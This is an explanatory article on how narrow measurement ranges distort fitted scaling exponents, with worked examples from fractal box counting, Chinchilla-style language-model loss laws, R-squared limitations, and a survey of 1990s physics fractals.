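# Scaling exponents fitted over a narrow range: box-counting dimensions, power laws and AI scaling trends

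## How a scaling exponent is measured

A scaling exponent describes how one quantity changes as another grows by a fixed factor. Doubling a square's width quadruples its area, whatever its starting size, so the exponent is 2. Physicists have reported exponents that are not whole numbers for clusters of particles, porous materials, rough surfaces and cracks. Since about 2020, AI researchers have also fitted exponents to language models, which are programs that learn to predict text. The data used to fit these exponents often cover a modest range of sizes. Malcai, Lidar and colleagues surveyed physics journals of the 1990s in *Scaling Range and Cutoffs in Empirical Fractals* and found that the largest size in a typical plot was between three and a hundred times the smallest.

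A scaling exponent is the power a in a power law, y = k·x^a, where k is a constant. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log k + a·log x, a straight line with slope a. Researchers therefore plot x and y on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal ratios, and read the exponent off the slope. A pure power law has no characteristic scale, meaning that doubling x multiplies y by 2^a whatever the starting value of x.

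The range of the data is measured in decades, where one decade is a factor of ten. Data from 1 to 100 cover two decades, and so do data from 0.3 to 30. Extending the first range to 200 doubles its upper limit but adds less than a third of a decade.

### Counting boxes

Fractals, shapes with detail at many scales, supply the standard example. Lay a grid of boxes with side ε over an object and count the boxes that contain some part of it. As Tan, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis*, explain, a line of length L needs about L/ε boxes, a flat region of area A about A/ε², and a solid of volume V about V/ε³. The power of ε is the ordinary dimension each time. Carrying the pattern over to any object gives N(ε) ≈ C/ε^D, and the box-counting dimension is the limit

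D = lim (ε → 0) of log N(ε) / (−log ε).

The constant C drops out of this ratio only as −log ε grows without bound, so it still affects the ratio at any real box size. With C = 2 and boxes a hundredth of a unit wide, the ratio exceeds D by log 2 / log 100, or 0.15. Fitting a slope to several box sizes removes this error, because C shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

*Fractal Curvature Measures and Image Analysis* (2015), a thesis on measuring fractals in digital images, describes the usual routine:

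1. Start with boxes a quarter to a third as wide as the image.
2. Count the boxes that contain any of the shape.
3. Shrink the boxes by a constant factor, such as 1.4, so that the points fall at roughly equal distances on a logarithmic axis. Count again, and stop at boxes of one to four pixels.
4. Plot log N against −log ε and fit a line by least squares, which means choosing the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical misses.

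Shifting the grid and keeping the lowest count improves the estimate, because the definition uses the fewest boxes that can cover the shape, and a grid in one fixed position may use more. For an image 1,000 pixels across, these conventions limit box sizes to a range of 1.8 to 2.5 decades, whatever the shape.

*Estimators of Fractal Dimension* (2011) counts boxes along the graph of a time series and gets 11 boxes at a width of 1/4 and 207 at a width of 1/32. On a log-log plot of box count against 1/width, the line through those two points has a slope of log(207/11) / log 8, or 1.41, over nine-tenths of a decade. A least-squares fit estimates the slope from more points.

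Real plots are seldom straight throughout, so the analyst has to choose which part to fit, called the scaling range. Deshmukh, Bradley and colleagues (2021), in *Towards automated extraction and characterization of scaling regions in dynamical systems*, observe that people often choose it by eye, which allows confirmation bias. They know of no formal result that connects the width of the range with the validity of the estimate; the working rule is that "wider is better". Their method fits a line to every interval above a minimum length, gives more weight to long intervals and good fits, and takes the most common slope. They tested it on 100,000 points from the Sierpinski triangle, a figure made of three half-size copies of itself. The method returned 1.585 ± 0.020, and the exact dimension is log 3 / log 2 ≈ 1.585. It gave the most weight to end points 1.7 decades apart.

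That is a good result on a mathematical object with a known answer. *Fractal Dimension Estimation with Persistent Homology* (2019) plots the error of the box-counting estimate for many possible choices of range, and reports difficulty finding a general method that worked well across different examples and sample sizes. Tan and colleagues more bluntly criticize a related technique, which counts pairs of nearby points instead of boxes. They write that the scaling region "is first assumed to exist—then found".

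### The limit and the interval

The box-counting dimension is defined as a limit as the boxes shrink toward zero size, but it is measured over a finite range of scales. The range lies between two cutoffs, the smallest and largest scales at which the power law holds or can be checked. Malcai and colleagues list the factors that set these cutoffs. The range can't extend below the size of the basic building blocks or above the size of the whole system. It may be much narrower if a process smooths out fine structure, or if the microscope has limited resolution or a small field of view.

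*Characterising New Physics Models by Effective Dimensionality of Parameter Space* (2010) box-counts an image of the Welsh coast, in which the coastline consists of 15,600 pixels, and finds a dimension of 1.25. The plot has a kink after about eleven halvings of the box size. Below this lower cutoff, the boxes pick out single pixels, so the slope reflects the image's pixels instead of the shape of the coast.

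For a case with no measurement error at all, take the Koch curve. Divide a line segment into three equal parts and replace the middle part with the two other sides of an equilateral triangle standing on it. Then do the same to each of the four new segments, and so on forever. Each step shrinks the scale by 3 and multiplies the number of pieces by 4. After n steps there are 4^n pieces of length 1/3^n, and it takes roughly 4^n boxes of that width to cover them, so

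D = log 4^n / log 3^n = log 4 / log 3 ≈ 1.26.

One decade covers only 2.1 of these steps. If the curve is drawn 10 centimetres wide with a pen that leaves a line 1 millimetre thick, the drawing spans two decades. That leaves room for four steps, which produce 256 segments, each 1.2 millimetres long. The segments from a fifth step would be shorter than the line is thick, so the drawing couldn't show them.

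Suppose the construction stopped after the fourth step. The result is a chain of 256 straight segments, whose dimension in the limit of small boxes is exactly 1. But when the boxes are wider than a segment, the box counts for the chain and the true Koch curve are nearly the same. If a log-log plot continued to finer scales, the slope for the chain would drift from about 1.26 down to 1 as the boxes shrank past the length of a segment. A gradual change like this is called a crossover, and the slope at any one scale is called the local slope. Someone with only the drawing can report 1.26 for the two decades it covers, but whether the limit is 1.26 or 1 depends on the curve's structure below the width of the pen.

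Fitting over a finite range of box sizes can also give a dimension that is impossible in the limit. The Sierpinski carpet, made by removing the middle ninth of a square, then the middle ninth of each remaining square, and so on, has dimension 1.89. *Reply to Comment on "Drip Paintings and Fractal Analysis"* (2008) reports that box counting the carpet at low resolution gave a D above 2, which is impossible for a flat figure. The estimate approached 1.89 as the resolution and the range of box sizes increased.

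### Parameters, tokens and loss

In AI, the resources a developer puts into training play the role of box size. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a language model. Training adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a body of text. D is the number of tokens in that text, not the fractal dimension. Compute, C, is the amount of arithmetic used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common approximation is C ≈ 6ND. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when training works out the corrections.

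The quantity on the vertical axis is the loss, L, the model's average prediction error on text. Lower is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

People usually call this the Chinchilla law, after a model that came out of the same work.

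| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| E | Irreducible loss: the error left to an ideal predictor, since nobody can foresee text perfectly | 1.69 |
| A, α | Size and exponent of the penalty for a model with finitely many parameters | 406.4 and 0.34 |
| B, β | Size and exponent of the penalty for finite training text | 410.7 and 0.28 |

With these values, using ten times as many parameters divides the model-size penalty by 2.2, and using ten times as many tokens divides the data penalty by 1.9. The models had from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, a range of 2.4 decades (factors of ten), and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, a range of two decades.

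The floor E makes this harder to read than a fractal plot. With unlimited training text, the last term disappears, and the formula gives a loss of 2.56 at 70 million parameters and 1.83 at 16 billion. On log-log axes, the loss curve flattens as the parameter count grows. Its local slope, ignoring the minus sign, falls from 0.12 at the small end to 0.03 at the large end, although α is 0.34 throughout. The curve becomes a straight line with slope α only after one subtracts E. E is not observed directly but estimated in the same fit as the exponents, so an error in E produces an error in the slope.

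Fitting the five-parameter formula also requires good runs across a broad set of combinations of N and D, while a plain curve of loss against compute requires only the best result at each budget (*Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs*, 2026). A wide range of N does not make up for a narrow range of D, or vice versa.

### Trends over time

Some of the best-known trends in AI are exponential in time, y = y₀·2^(t/T), where t is the date and T is the doubling time. Plotting log y against t gives a straight line, so only the vertical axis is logarithmic. The slope is a rate per year, whereas the exponent of a power law relating two sizes has no units.

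For a trend over time, the useful measure of range is how many decades, or factors of ten, the measured quantity has grown. The ratio of the dates is meaningless because it depends on where the calendar starts (2026 is 1.003 times 2020). A quantity that doubles every year for seven years grows 128-fold, a little over two decades. One that grows by half over the same period covers less than a fifth of a decade, so a straight line through its points on a log scale is weak evidence of exponential growth, however many years of data there are.

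Extending a plot of loss against compute by another factor of ten requires a training run ten times as large, whereas extending a time trend by a year only requires waiting. Forecasts from a time trend can therefore be checked as time passes, without anyone paying to extend it.

### Summary, evidence and forecast

People use a fitted line to make three claims, each of which needs separate support: that the line summarises the data, that the data follow a power law, and that the line will hold outside the range of the data.

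To summarise the data, a fitted slope only has to match them closely within the measured range. "The slope is 1.26 between one millimetre and ten centimetres" is a fair description of the 256-segment chain, even though the chain has straight edges at smaller scales.

Showing that a relation follows a power law requires comparing the power law with other curves that look similar over the same range, and using a range wide enough for them to diverge. A small error on the fitted slope does not support the claim, because calculating that error assumes the line is straight. Hoffmann and colleagues state that they assumed a power law between the compute budget and the best model size. When they fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last thirds of the points along the frontier of lowest loss, the lines led to different predictions, and they left that curvature to future work.

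A forecast needs some reason to think that no cutoff or crossover lies between the data and the target. Its success is partly independent of whether the power-law claim is true, since a gently bending curve may forecast well over a short distance and a genuine power law will fail at its cutoff. In one of their three methods, Hoffmann and colleagues used budgets of up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP to estimate the best model size at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, 2.3 decades higher, which was the budget of an existing model named Gopher. All three methods pointed to a model much smaller than Gopher, trained on more text. They built one, Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters, and it did better on nearly every test. The forecast that a smaller model would do better succeeded, but this does little to determine the exponent, since they had just two comparable runs at that scale and none in between.

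The loss formula has done less well at forecasting. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested it first on runs similar to those used for the fit and then on runs with more compute, and the formula fell further short as the gap in compute grew.

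## What a narrow range does to a fitted line

A fitted slope usually comes with a standard error, an estimate of how much the slope would vary if someone repeated the measurements. The usual formula assumes that the points scatter independently around a straight line. Narrowing the range increases the standard error, but it also makes a bend in the data harder to see, which the formula doesn't account for.

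### The error of a slope and of a forecast

Suppose n points are equally spaced along the horizontal axis of a log-log plot and span W decades. Let u be the base-10 logarithm of the size, measured from the middle of the data, and let y be the base-10 logarithm of the measured quantity. The scatter, s, is the standard deviation of the y values around the true line. The least-squares slope is the sum of u·y divided by S, the sum of u². If the errors in y are independent, the variance of the slope is s²·S/S² = s²/S, and its standard error is s/√S.

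Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give S for equal spacing Δ as Δ²·n(n² − 1)/12. Putting Δ = W/(n − 1) makes S close to nW²/12 when n is large, so

standard error of the slope ≈ (s/W)·√(12/n).

Halving the range doubles the error, and it takes four times as many points to make up for that.

A forecast m decades from the middle of the data has two sources of error. The height of the line at the middle is uncertain by s/√n, and the uncertainty in the slope grows in proportion to m. The two are independent, so their squares add:

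forecast error ≈ (s/√n)·√(1 + 12(m/W)²).

Far from the data, the error therefore depends on the ratio of the extrapolation distance to the range of the data. Extrapolating three decades from one decade of data is as risky as extrapolating twelve decades from four.

A better method of analysis can't avoid this limit. *Detectability limits of scaling laws* (Kirkley, 2026) derives the smallest difference between two exponents that any method can detect, for systems such as cities that researchers follow over time. With independent, normally distributed scatter, the limit at two standard errors has the same form as the slope formula: 2s/√V, where V is the total variation in log size within the systems. A city whose population never changes adds nothing to V, no matter how many years of records it has.

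The points at the ends of the range influence a forecast most. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to language models of roughly 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, a range of nine-tenths of a decade. If the loss were a pure power law, then by their formula, measuring it 1% too high at 34 million would raise the forecast for 268 million by 1.6%. The same error at 4 million would lower the forecast by 1.1%.

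Mistakes at the small end are a problem because small models are more sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that developers choose before training. Lourie and colleagues tried random combinations of these settings and found that 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. An equally thorough search at every size will tend to leave the smallest models furthest above their best loss, which makes the line too steep. They could not fit a reliable law with 4 or 16 combinations per size, and got an accurate one only with 256.

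### A bend hidden by the scatter

The formulas above assume that the true relation is straight. Suppose instead that it bends slightly:

y = 0.5u + 0.05u².

The local slope, 0.5 + 0.1u, rises from 0.45 to 0.55 across one decade of data. For ten evenly spaced points with a scatter of 0.02 in log10 units, or about 5%, a straight-line fit gives a slope of 0.5 on average, with a standard error of 0.02. R-squared, the share of the variation in y that the line accounts for, is about 0.98.

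The best-fitting line runs 0.007 below the curve at the two ends and 0.005 above it in the middle. The typical gap is 0.0045, less than a quarter of the scatter, so nobody would see it on the plot.

Extending the line three decades past the data takes it 3.5 decades from the middle of the data. The forecast there has a stated error of 0.07 in log10 units, or 17%. But the curve is 0.61 above the line at that point, nearly nine times the stated error, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 4.

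The same curve is much easier to recognise over a wider range. Every fit in the table uses ten points with the same scatter. The last column gives the result of fitting a quadratic instead of a straight line.

| Range | Typical gap between curve and best line | Gap as a multiple of the scatter | R-squared of the line | Fitted coefficient of u² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 decade | 0.0045 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.05 ± 0.07 |
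| 2 decades | 0.018 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.05 ± 0.018 |
| 4 decades | 0.072 | 3.6 | 0.99 | 0.05 ± 0.004 |

The gap grows as W² because the bend is proportional to u², and u at the edge of the data is W/2. Fitting a straight line removes the average height of the bend but leaves its shape. The standard error of the coefficient of u² is roughly (s/W²)·√(180/n), so doubling the range reduces it as much as using sixteen times as many points. Within a single decade, detecting this bend at two standard errors would take about 115 points.

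The stated error of 17% is small only because a straight-line fit assumes there is no bend. Fitting a quadratic to the same ten points over one decade gives a forecast three decades away that is uncertain by a factor of about 7 in either direction.

A least-squares slope can also mislead because it is a weighted average of the local slopes, with the most weight in the middle of the range and none at the ends. If the curve steepens steadily, the fitted slope is below the local slope at the upper end, and further below the slope the curve eventually reaches.

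*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) simulates an AI swarm in which several kinds of failure grow with the swarm's size, each with its own exponent. The sum of several power laws bends upward because the term with the largest exponent gradually dominates. A straight-line fit to the detected failures between sizes 384 and 3,184, just over nine-tenths of a decade, gave an exponent of 0.91, but their long-run exponent was 1.15. The difference matters in that simulation because someone who fitted 0.91 would conclude that safety efforts were keeping pace with the swarm's growth.

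### What happens when the fit leaves out a floor

Loss curves have a bend built in, because of the floor E. Write L = E + A·x^(−α), where x is the number of parameters, the number of tokens or the compute. Differentiating log L with respect to log x gives the local slope, ignoring the minus sign:

local slope = α·(L − E)/L = α·(1 − E/L).

The slope is close to α only while the loss L is far above the floor E, and it falls toward zero as L approaches E. For the Chinchilla law with unlimited training text, a straight line fitted to log L from 70 million to 16 billion parameters has a slope of about 0.06, less than a fifth of the true exponent of 0.34, even though its R-squared is about 0.96.

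In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted loss against model size, with and without a floor, for six models from Pythia, a family of language models all trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the average squared error almost ten times as large. They warn that this omission can easily understate exponents by more than a factor of two. A loss curve that looks straight on a log-log plot therefore doesn't confirm a power law above a floor.

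Including the floor creates a different problem, because the fit has to estimate E from data that may lie well above it. Suppose someone subtracts a floor of 1.74 from the Chinchilla curve when the true value is 1.69, an error of 3%. At 16 billion parameters, the local slope of the remaining loss is then 0.53 instead of 0.34. If they subtract 1.64, the slope is 0.25. The same errors change the slope much less at 70 million parameters, where the loss is further above the floor.

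*Skaling* (2026) reports that loss data constrain E only weakly and that the other fitted values shift to compensate. As one remedy, it tests fitting the differences in loss between pairs of runs in which one run had at least as much of each input and reached a lower loss. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels E, which is then estimated separately. On two data sets, this reduced most of the Chinchilla formula's extrapolation errors, which suggests that a poor estimate of E had contributed to them. Some of the improvement may instead come from the extra weight that the pairs give to runs at the edges of the data.

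Lourie and colleagues found the same problem when they compared separate fits, each based on 128 training runs at the same four sizes. The fitted curves agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely. At large enough sizes, a forecast of the loss is little more than an estimate of the floor.

This affected a practical comparison between two versions of the transformer, the standard network design for language models. The first version normalises the signals (rescales them to a standard size) before each processing step, and the second does so afterwards. When each version was fitted with its own floor, the second appeared to overtake the first somewhere beyond the tested sizes. When both were fitted with a shared floor, the first stayed ahead. The two ways of fitting predicted performance at a larger, held-out size about equally well, so the data did not show which was right. Lourie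 and colleagues preferred the first version, partly because it did better near the data, where the fits are most reliable.

A constant added to the horizontal variable causes a similar bend. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) considers parameter counts that are too high by a fixed number c. The local slope is then multiplied by N/(N + c), which is close to 1 for large models and much smaller for small ones. The single fitted exponent is a compromise between these slopes, so it depends on the range of sizes.

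The power law may also fail at the small end of the range. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) describes a plateau where a model has seen too little data to do better than a best guess. Once the floor is subtracted, the straight section of the curve lies between this plateau and the floor.

### Why R-squared says little about shape

A high R-squared is often the main evidence for a power law, but it mostly measures how large the trend is compared with the scatter. In the worked example, the trend contributes a variance of 0.025 and the scatter only 0.0004. If the slope were 0.05 instead of 0.5, R-squared would drop to about 0.4, although the standard error of the slope and the hidden bend would be the same. Over four decades, where the bend is obvious, R-squared is no lower than over one.

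Box counting guarantees a strong trend, because covering a pattern with smaller boxes never takes fewer of them. Halley, Hartley and colleagues (2004), in *Uses and abuses of fractal methodology in ecology*, point out that any pattern, fractal or not, will give a high R-squared. They cite a joke known as Baker's lemma: "even an elephant appears linear if plotted on log–log axes".

Spiess and Neumeyer (2010), in *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, measured how poorly R-squared tells curves apart. They added random noise to a known S-shaped curve with 26 points, making 2,000 data sets at each of six noise levels, and fitted nine similar formulas to every data set. In one comparison, the true formula had 16 orders of magnitude more support than a rival on a standard measure of evidence, but the two R-squared values, adjusted for the number of parameters, were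 0.99998 and 0.99958.

They also used different criteria to pick the best formula for each data set. At a low noise level, choosing the formula with the highest adjusted R-squared found the true one 43% of the time. Using the corrected Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, found it 82% of the time. At the highest noise level, even this method found it only about half the time, so a better criterion helps only if the data contain enough information to distinguish the candidate formulas. Likelihood tests serve a similar purpose for comparing distributions fitted to data on how often events of different sizes occur.

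A comparison also depends on which alternatives it includes. Barkeshli and colleagues compared their power laws with exponential curves, and when they varied the amount of training text, the power laws had 50 to 100 times less squared error. This is good evidence against an exponential, which does most of its falling within little more than a tenfold range. It is much weaker evidence against a gently bending curve, and some other formulas for loss fit almost as well.

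### When the points are not independent

The factor √(12/n) in the slope formula is valid only if each point adds new information. Successive box counts don't, because they all come from the same object. Every occupied small box lies inside an occupied larger one, so an accidental gap or cluster affects the counts at several sizes. Going from ten box sizes to forty between the same two limits would halve the stated error but add little information about the object. As Halley and colleagues note, the fitted slope may still be reasonable, but the usual confidence intervals and p-values do not apply. The deviations also differ in size from one scale to another, which violates another assumption of the formula.

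In *Accuracy analysis of the box-counting algorithm*, Górski, Drożdż and colleagues (2011) tested the stated errors on mathematical fractals whose exact dimensions they knew. The real errors were up to ten times as large. For fractals in the plane, such as the Sierpinski triangle, they put the real error at about 0.06 with 1,000 data points and 0.02 with 100,000. For jagged curves, such as the graph of a time series, the errors were 0.2 and 0.1. These were perfect fractals without measurement noise, so the errors for real objects should be larger.

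The same problem appears in data that follow cities over time. Kirkley studied personal income and population in 381 US metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2019. A city with unusually high income for its size tends to stay that way for many years, so each annual figure largely repeats the last. Treating these deviations as independent made the exponent look six times more precise than it was. Some competing theories predict exponents that differ by only 0.05. Telling them apart would take about 20 years of data from all 381 areas with the best possible method, nearly 40 with the usual one, and centuries or millennia with data from a single city.

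For box counting, Halley and colleagues suggest measuring a separate slope at each scale by taking a sample of occupied boxes and counting how many of their sub-boxes are occupied. These slopes are statistically independent across scales, so an analyst can test whether they change steadily with scale. Another option is to simulate many objects with a known dimension, run the same analysis on each, and use the spread of the results as the error.

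### Choosing which part to fit

The stated error also leaves out the uncertainty from choosing the scaling range. *On the fractal dimension of the Duffing attractor* (2013) box-counts the set of states that a driven oscillator settles into, using 1,592 points. One choice of range gives a dimension of 1.330 ± 0.029. Including one more box size changes it to 1.280 ± 0.036. The paper describes the two values as equally reliable within their errors, but uses the range with the smallest standard error. Choosing a range this way favours ranges where the box counts happen to fall close to a straight line on the log-log plot, so the stated error is likely to be too small.

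More data does not remove the problem. *Fractal Dimension Estimation with Persistent Homology* calculates the box-counting error for a million points on the Sierpinski triangle, using many pairs of end points for the fitted range. Two other methods had errors below 0.002 for samples of that size, and box counting matched them only for certain ranges.

When one box covers the whole object, the count is 1 whatever the object's shape. At the smallest scale, the number of data points also affects the count. *Estimators of Fractal Dimension* therefore leaves out both extremes before fitting, which makes the usable range narrower than the measured one.

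Widening the range helps only if the added scales are free of errors. Halley and colleagues took simulated fractals on square grids and gave each pixel a 0.032% chance of flipping between empty and occupied. That changes about 20 pixels on a grid 256 pixels wide and over 1,300 on a grid 2,048 wide. For sparse fractals, the stray pixels pulled the estimated dimension toward 2, and the larger grid gave the worse estimate even though it covered nearly another decade of scale.

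### Checks on a fitted line

A plot of the local slope against scale shows a bend more directly than the log-log plot does. A power law should appear as a plateau. Halley and colleagues plotted local slopes for maps of Ireland and Greece, fitting five consecutive box sizes at a time. A country's land area is two-dimensional in the limit of small boxes, but large boxes also pick up the irregular coast, which lowers the slope. For Ireland and mainland Greece, the slope rose toward 2 as the boxes shrank. When the Greek islands were included, the slope for Greece no longer settled toward 2.

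Local slopes are noisy when the range is narrow, because each is fitted over an even shorter stretch. In the worked example, fitting the lower and upper five points separately gives slopes that differ by 0.06 on average, with a standard error of 0.08. Over four decades, the difference is 0.22 ± 0.02. A plateau over one decade may therefore just mean that the data are too noisy to show a change in slope.

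A related check is to look at the residuals, the gaps between the points and the line. Random scatter should leave no pattern in them, while a bend puts the points on one side of the line at both ends and on the other side in the middle. In *Correcting for finite spatial scales of self-similarity when calculating the fractal dimensions*, Berntson and Stoll (1997) fit a line, test the residuals for curvature, and remove the most extreme box sizes until the test finds no curvature. For one curve with a true dimension of 1.33, built in only five steps, fitting all the box sizes gave 1.24 and fitting the trimmed range gave 1.30. Across six types of curve, fits to all the box sizes were 6% to 25% too low when the curves had the fewest steps.

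The procedure works well when part of the range is clearly wrong, as it is for these unfinished fractals. But removing points also makes curvature harder to detect, so the test may pass only because the range has become too short. The worked example would fail the test over four decades but usually pass it over one.

Fitting a line over many ranges shows how much the slope depends on the range chosen. Deshmukh and colleagues tried their interval-fitting method on the curve y = x² between 0 and 2, using linear axes. The curve has no straight part, and the method returned a slope of 2.51 ± 0.63. The wide spread is a sign that no single slope describes the data. *Estimating fractal dimensions* (2021) describes an automatic alternative that divides the plot into nearly straight pieces and uses the longest, which amounts to finding the widest plateau in the local slopes. This method avoids choosing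 the range by eye, but it may not work well when a plot has two straight sections with different slopes.

The most direct test of a forecast is to leave out the largest scales, fit the rest, and see whether the line predicts the omitted points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends this for loss curves, along with inspecting the residuals. In the worked example, a new point one decade beyond the data would miss the line by 0.11, about three times the expected error, including the point's own scatter. That point is more informative about the bend than the ten points inside the original decade. A point only half a decade beyond the data would miss by about one and a half times the expected error, which could easily be chance.

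Lourie and colleagues tested their scaling law this way, fitting models of up to 34 million parameters and predicting the best losses at 268 million, eight times larger. The typical error was about 0.0045 bits per character. This result supports forecasts over roughly another factor of ten in model size, for models tuned as carefully as theirs. It does little to determine the floor, which is why their separate fits still diverged at larger sizes.

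## Ninety-six published fractals and a random model that imitates them

Extending the range is a good test of a fitted line, but many real objects have only a narrow range. To find out how much range physicists had in practice, Malcai and colleagues searched a database for experimental papers in *Physical Review A* to *E* and *Physical Review Letters* from January 1990 to December 1996 with the word "fractal" in the title or abstract. Of the 165 papers they found, 86 included a log-log plot with a straight section, and ten of those had two, for a total of 96 plots. For each plot, they recorded the fractal dimension and the width of the straight section in decades.

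### How wide the ranges were

The 96 ranges have a mean and median of 1.3 decades. Eighty-two lie between 0.5 and 2 decades, and nine are wider. Thirty cover less than one decade. The list gives the following averages by type of system; four plots belong to two types and count in both.

| Type of system | Plots | Average range (decades) | Widest range (decades) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation (particles sticking together in clusters) | 29 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
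| Porous media | 19 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Surfaces and fronts | 18 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| High-energy particle collisions | 10 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Critical phenomena | 8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Fracture | 6 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Vibrations, random walks and turbulence | 10 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

Six of the nine ranges above two decades come from rough surfaces and fronts. These are often self-affine, meaning that a small piece resembles the whole only when stretched by different factors in different directions. Pieces of a self-similar object, such as the Koch curve, need the same factor in every direction. This difference affects the range because an experimenter can start with a front as long as the equipment allows, whereas a self-similar cluster has to grow to its full size.

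In a 1998 essay, *The Limited Scaling Range of Empirical Fractals*, Avnir, Biham and colleagues discounted the two widest cases. One was an exact Koch curve that the experimenters had built on purpose. The other was a corroding aluminium front, whose discoverers had claimed a close fit only for the first three decades of the range.

A power law can hold over a much wider range than a published plot shows. Critical phenomena are an example. They occur at transitions such as percolation, the point at which randomly placed pieces first connect across a whole sample. Theory predicts fractal structure at these transitions at every scale up to the size of the system, and simulations match this prediction. Yet the survey's plots of critical phenomena average only one decade.

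The survey also does not establish why each line ended. Some lines ended where the data ran out, such as at the edge of the microscope's view, and may well continue beyond that range. Others ended where the curve bent, so they do not continue. The published histogram includes both kinds without separating them.

### Why a wider range is hard to grow

Malcai and colleagues suspected that the objects themselves often limited the scaling range. If the instruments were responsible, at least a few self-similar fractals should have happened to suit the equipment and shown ranges far above two decades, but almost none did.

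They worked out the limit for the branched islands that form when a beam of atoms lands on a clean metal surface. Each atom hops at random until it meets an island and sticks. The islands resemble those in diffusion-limited aggregation, a computer model in which wandering particles attach to a cluster one at a time. The model gives a fractal dimension of about 1.7 in two dimensions, and its largest simulated clusters, with some 30 million particles, stay fractal over many factors of ten in length.

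On a real surface, the fractal range of an island runs from the width of a branch, at best one atom, to the distance between neighbouring islands, since islands that grow further merge. That distance depends on how fast atoms hop, h, and how fast they arrive, F:

distance between islands ∝ (h/F)^(1/6).

To space the islands ten times further apart, the experimenter has to make h/F a million times larger. Slowing the beam does this, but it also gives atoms on the edge of an island time to creep into the gaps between the branches. The branches then thicken, which raises the lower cutoff. Combining the two effects gives the time needed to grow an island with a fractal range of Δ decades:

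t = 10^(K·Δ)/ν.

Here ν, the rate at which an atom attempts to hop, is about 10^12 per second, and K depends on how much more easily a lone atom moves than one at an edge. Aluminium is the most favourable of the three metals considered, with a K of about 6.6. By this formula, two decades take 13 seconds, two and a half take seven hours, and three take about 18 months.

The paper dismisses two and a half decades as unfeasible because such experiments usually last no more than a few hours. That seems a little strict, since the run would take seven hours, but three decades would clearly take too long. Growth time rises exponentially with the number of decades, or equivalently as roughly the 6.6th power of the island's size.

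This argument covers islands on surfaces. The authors conjecture that a similar competition between growth and smoothing limits other structures that form away from equilibrium, but they do not derive this. Where the argument applies, it makes the narrow range less suspicious. The growth process has no preferred scale between the two cutoffs, so the power law is real but holds only between them.

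### Rods scattered at random

A line over one or two decades can also come from an object with no self-similarity. Hamburger, Biham and Avnir, in *Apparent Fractality Emerging from Models of Random Distributions*, placed M rods of length d independently and at random along a line of length 1, allowing overlaps. (Hamburger later published as Lidar, so three of the survey's four authors also worked on this model.) The only lengths in the arrangement are the rod length and the average spacing.

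The expected box count follows from the chance that a box is empty. A box of width r misses a rod only if the rod's centre is at least d/2 beyond either end of the box. This excludes a stretch of length r + d, so one rod misses the box with probability 1 − (r + d). All M rods miss it with probability (1 − r − d)^M. There are 1/r boxes, so the expected number of occupied boxes is

N(r) = (1/r)·[1 − (1 − r − d)^M].

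Two cutoffs divide the plot of log N against log r into three parts. When the boxes are smaller than a rod, each rod looks like an ordinary line, and halving the box size doubles the count. The lower cutoff is therefore r₀ = d. When the boxes are larger than the average gap between rods, nearly every box is occupied, and halving the box size also doubles the count. The upper cutoff is therefore r₁ = 1/M − d. Below r₀ and above r₁, the slope is 1, ignoring the minus sign.

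At box sizes in between, a typical occupied box contains a single rod. Halving the box usually leaves the rod inside one of the halves, so the number of occupied boxes rises slowly and the slope falls below 1. An experimenter would normally fit this middle section, since it lies between the size of the building blocks and the scale at which every box is occupied.

The width of the middle section depends only on the coverage, η = Md, which is the total length of the rods as a fraction of the line:

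range in decades = log₁₀(r₁/r₀) = log₁₀[(1 − η)/η].

For a large number of rods, differentiating log N gives the local slope:

D(r) = 1 − x/(e^(x+η) − 1), with x = Mr.

At the middle of the range on a logarithmic axis, r = √(r₀r₁) and x = √(η(1 − η)). The value of D at this point is the model's estimate of the apparent fractal dimension. The table gives results for two coverages. The last three rows come from fitting a least-squares line to ten evenly spaced points on the exact curve between the cutoffs.

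| | Coverage 0.1 | Coverage 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Range between the cutoffs (decades) | 0.95 | 2.0 |
| Local slope at the lower cutoff | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Local slope in the middle | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Local slope at the upper cutoff | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Slope of the fitted line | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| R-squared | 0.998 | 0.97 |
| Typical gap between the curve and the line | 1.3% | 5.6% |

At a coverage of 0.1, someone who saw only the plot could report a fractal dimension of 0.42 over almost one decade, with an excellent R-squared. Lidar, Malcai and colleagues (1996) point out in *Randomness and Apparent Fractality* that noise in a real experiment could easily hide the plot's slight bend.

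The log-log plot is nearly straight because its slope starts near 1, dips and returns to 1. This gives the plot an inflection point between the cutoffs, and any smooth curve is close to straight around such a point. At high coverage, the cutoffs are so close together that the slope doesn't fall far between them, so a line fits well but spans a short range. At low coverage, the cutoffs are farther apart, the slope falls further and the fit is worse. Requiring at least a decade of range keeps the coverage below 1/11, and requiring an R-squared of about 0.97 or more keeps the range to about two decades. The survey found roughly the same limits.

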